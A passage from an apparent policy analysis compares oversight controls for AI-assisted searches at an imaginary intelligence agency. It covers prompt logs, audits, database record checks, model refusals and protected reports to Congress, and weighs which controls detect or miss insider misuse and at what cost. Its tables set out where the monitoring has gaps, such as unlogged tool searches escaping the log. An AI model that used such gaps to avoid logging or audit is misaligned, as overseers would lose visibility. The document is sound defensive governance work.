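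The agency can add a witness. When the FBI allows a search solely for evidence of a crime, technical staff run it and pass the results to the person who asked. If the imaginary agency had technical staff run all searches on candidates, the deputy would need at least one more person's cooperation.

### The controls compared

Verdicts in italics are judgments. The others follow from how similar controls worked in the surveillance record, but nobody has publicly tested any of them on classified AI.

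| Control | Former partner | Protesters | Unlogged searches | Political order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule with numerical limits | Misses | *May prevent* | *Misses* | *Misses* |
| Log of prompts and searches | Records but does not flag | Records but does not flag | Misses | *Misses* |
| Databases off by default | *Misses* | Misses | *Prevents searches in other databases* | *Misses* |
| Lawyer's approval | May prevent | Misses if the lawyer shares the reading | Misses | *Misses* |
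| Random sample of 2,000 prompts | Almost always misses | Detects only if the reviewer rejects the reading | Misses | *Misses* |
| Check against personnel files | *May detect or prevent* | *Misses* | *Misses* | *Misses* |
| Outside lawyers who see the legal opinions | *Misses* | Detects | Misses | *Misses* |
| Tests after each update | *Misses* | *Misses* | *Detects* | *Misses* |
| Comparison with database records | *Misses* | *Misses* | *Detects* | *May detect* |
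| Company monitoring and model refusals | *Misses* | *May prevent or detect* | *Misses* | *May prevent* |
| Penalties | May prevent | *Misses* | *Misses* | *Misses* |
| Protected reports to Congress | Rarely detect | *May detect* | *Rarely detect* | *May detect* |

The controls also differ in how much time they take and how many more people learn secrets. The hours below are estimates for the imaginary agency.

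| Control | Cost in time | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule with numerical limits | Weeks of negotiation, and delays when a large project is urgent | Little, unless the published limits help targets avoid detection |
| Log of prompts and searches | Little staff time once it works | A new store of sensitive information |
| Databases off by default | Seconds per task | None |
| Lawyer's approval | Minutes to days, and longer for sensitive requests | Lawyers learn about more cases |
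| Random sample of 2,000 prompts | 67 hours a year for a quick reading | Auditors see work from many programs |
| Check against personnel files | 20 hours a year | Auditors learn about employees' private lives |
| Outside lawyers who see the legal opinions | About 330 hours for 2,000 prompts, at ten minutes each | People outside the agency see operations and legal memos |
| Tests after each update | A day or two per update | Almost none, because the data is invented |
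| Comparison with database records | About 300 hours a year to explain mismatches | A second set of records that shows whom the agency is investigating |
| Company monitoring and model refusals | Interruptions, and time to review alerts | Company staff may see prompts |
| Penalties | Inquiries that can last months, and useful searches that nervous staff avoid | Investigators see the disputed work |
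| Protected reports to Congress | Time to investigate mistaken complaints | Little, if complaints stay in secure channels |

Requiring approval is practical when there are few searches. If a lawyer spent 20 minutes on each of the 9,089 queries from the FBI's first year under the 2024 law, the reviews would take about 3,000 hours, which is less than a year's work for two full-time lawyers. Delay can be a bigger problem than the lawyers' time. Several witnesses told the inspector general that some requests for sensitive searches had waited weeks or months, though some of them thought such careful review was appropriate.

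### The smallest useful set

A check is independent, for this purpose, if the people who commit the misuse don't control it. On that definition, four controls give every case at least one realistic chance of detection:

- Software compares the people whom the model looks up with each user's personnel file, and an auditor outside the user's office reads the matches.
- Lawyers outside the agency read a random sample of prompts and every request that affects more than 100 Americans. They also see the legal opinions the agency relies on.
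- The databases keep their own record of searches. An outside office receives it directly and compares it with the AI log.
- Employees and contractors can report misuse to the congressional intelligence committees without first telling the agency, and the law protects them from retaliation.

All of these controls except insider reports require a log of prompts and searches. Removing any one control leaves a gap. Without the personnel check, auditors again have only a 2 percent chance of finding the analyst. Without the outside lawyers, the office's own reading of the law prevails unless one of its analysts objects. Without the databases' records, the agent's searches stay hidden unless someone happens to notice them. Without protected reports, the political order is likely to come out only if the deputy forgot about a database.

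For the imaginary agency, the first three would take about 850 hours a year, or half of one reviewer's working time, assuming 200 large requests that each take an hour to review. The bigger drawback is that outside lawyers and a second office would see some of the agency's most sensitive work. The agency could limit this by using a few cleared staff from an inspector general's office, but the president could dismiss the inspector general. Lawyers who work for Congress would be safer from dismissal, but the executive branch would probably resist giving them routine access to operational records.

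The set leaves out restrictive defaults, even though they have the best evidence, because they prevent misuse rather than detect it. An agency should adopt them anyway, since they add only seconds to each task and expose no secrets. It should next add tests after each update, which could find an unlogged tool before anyone uses it to search for a real person.
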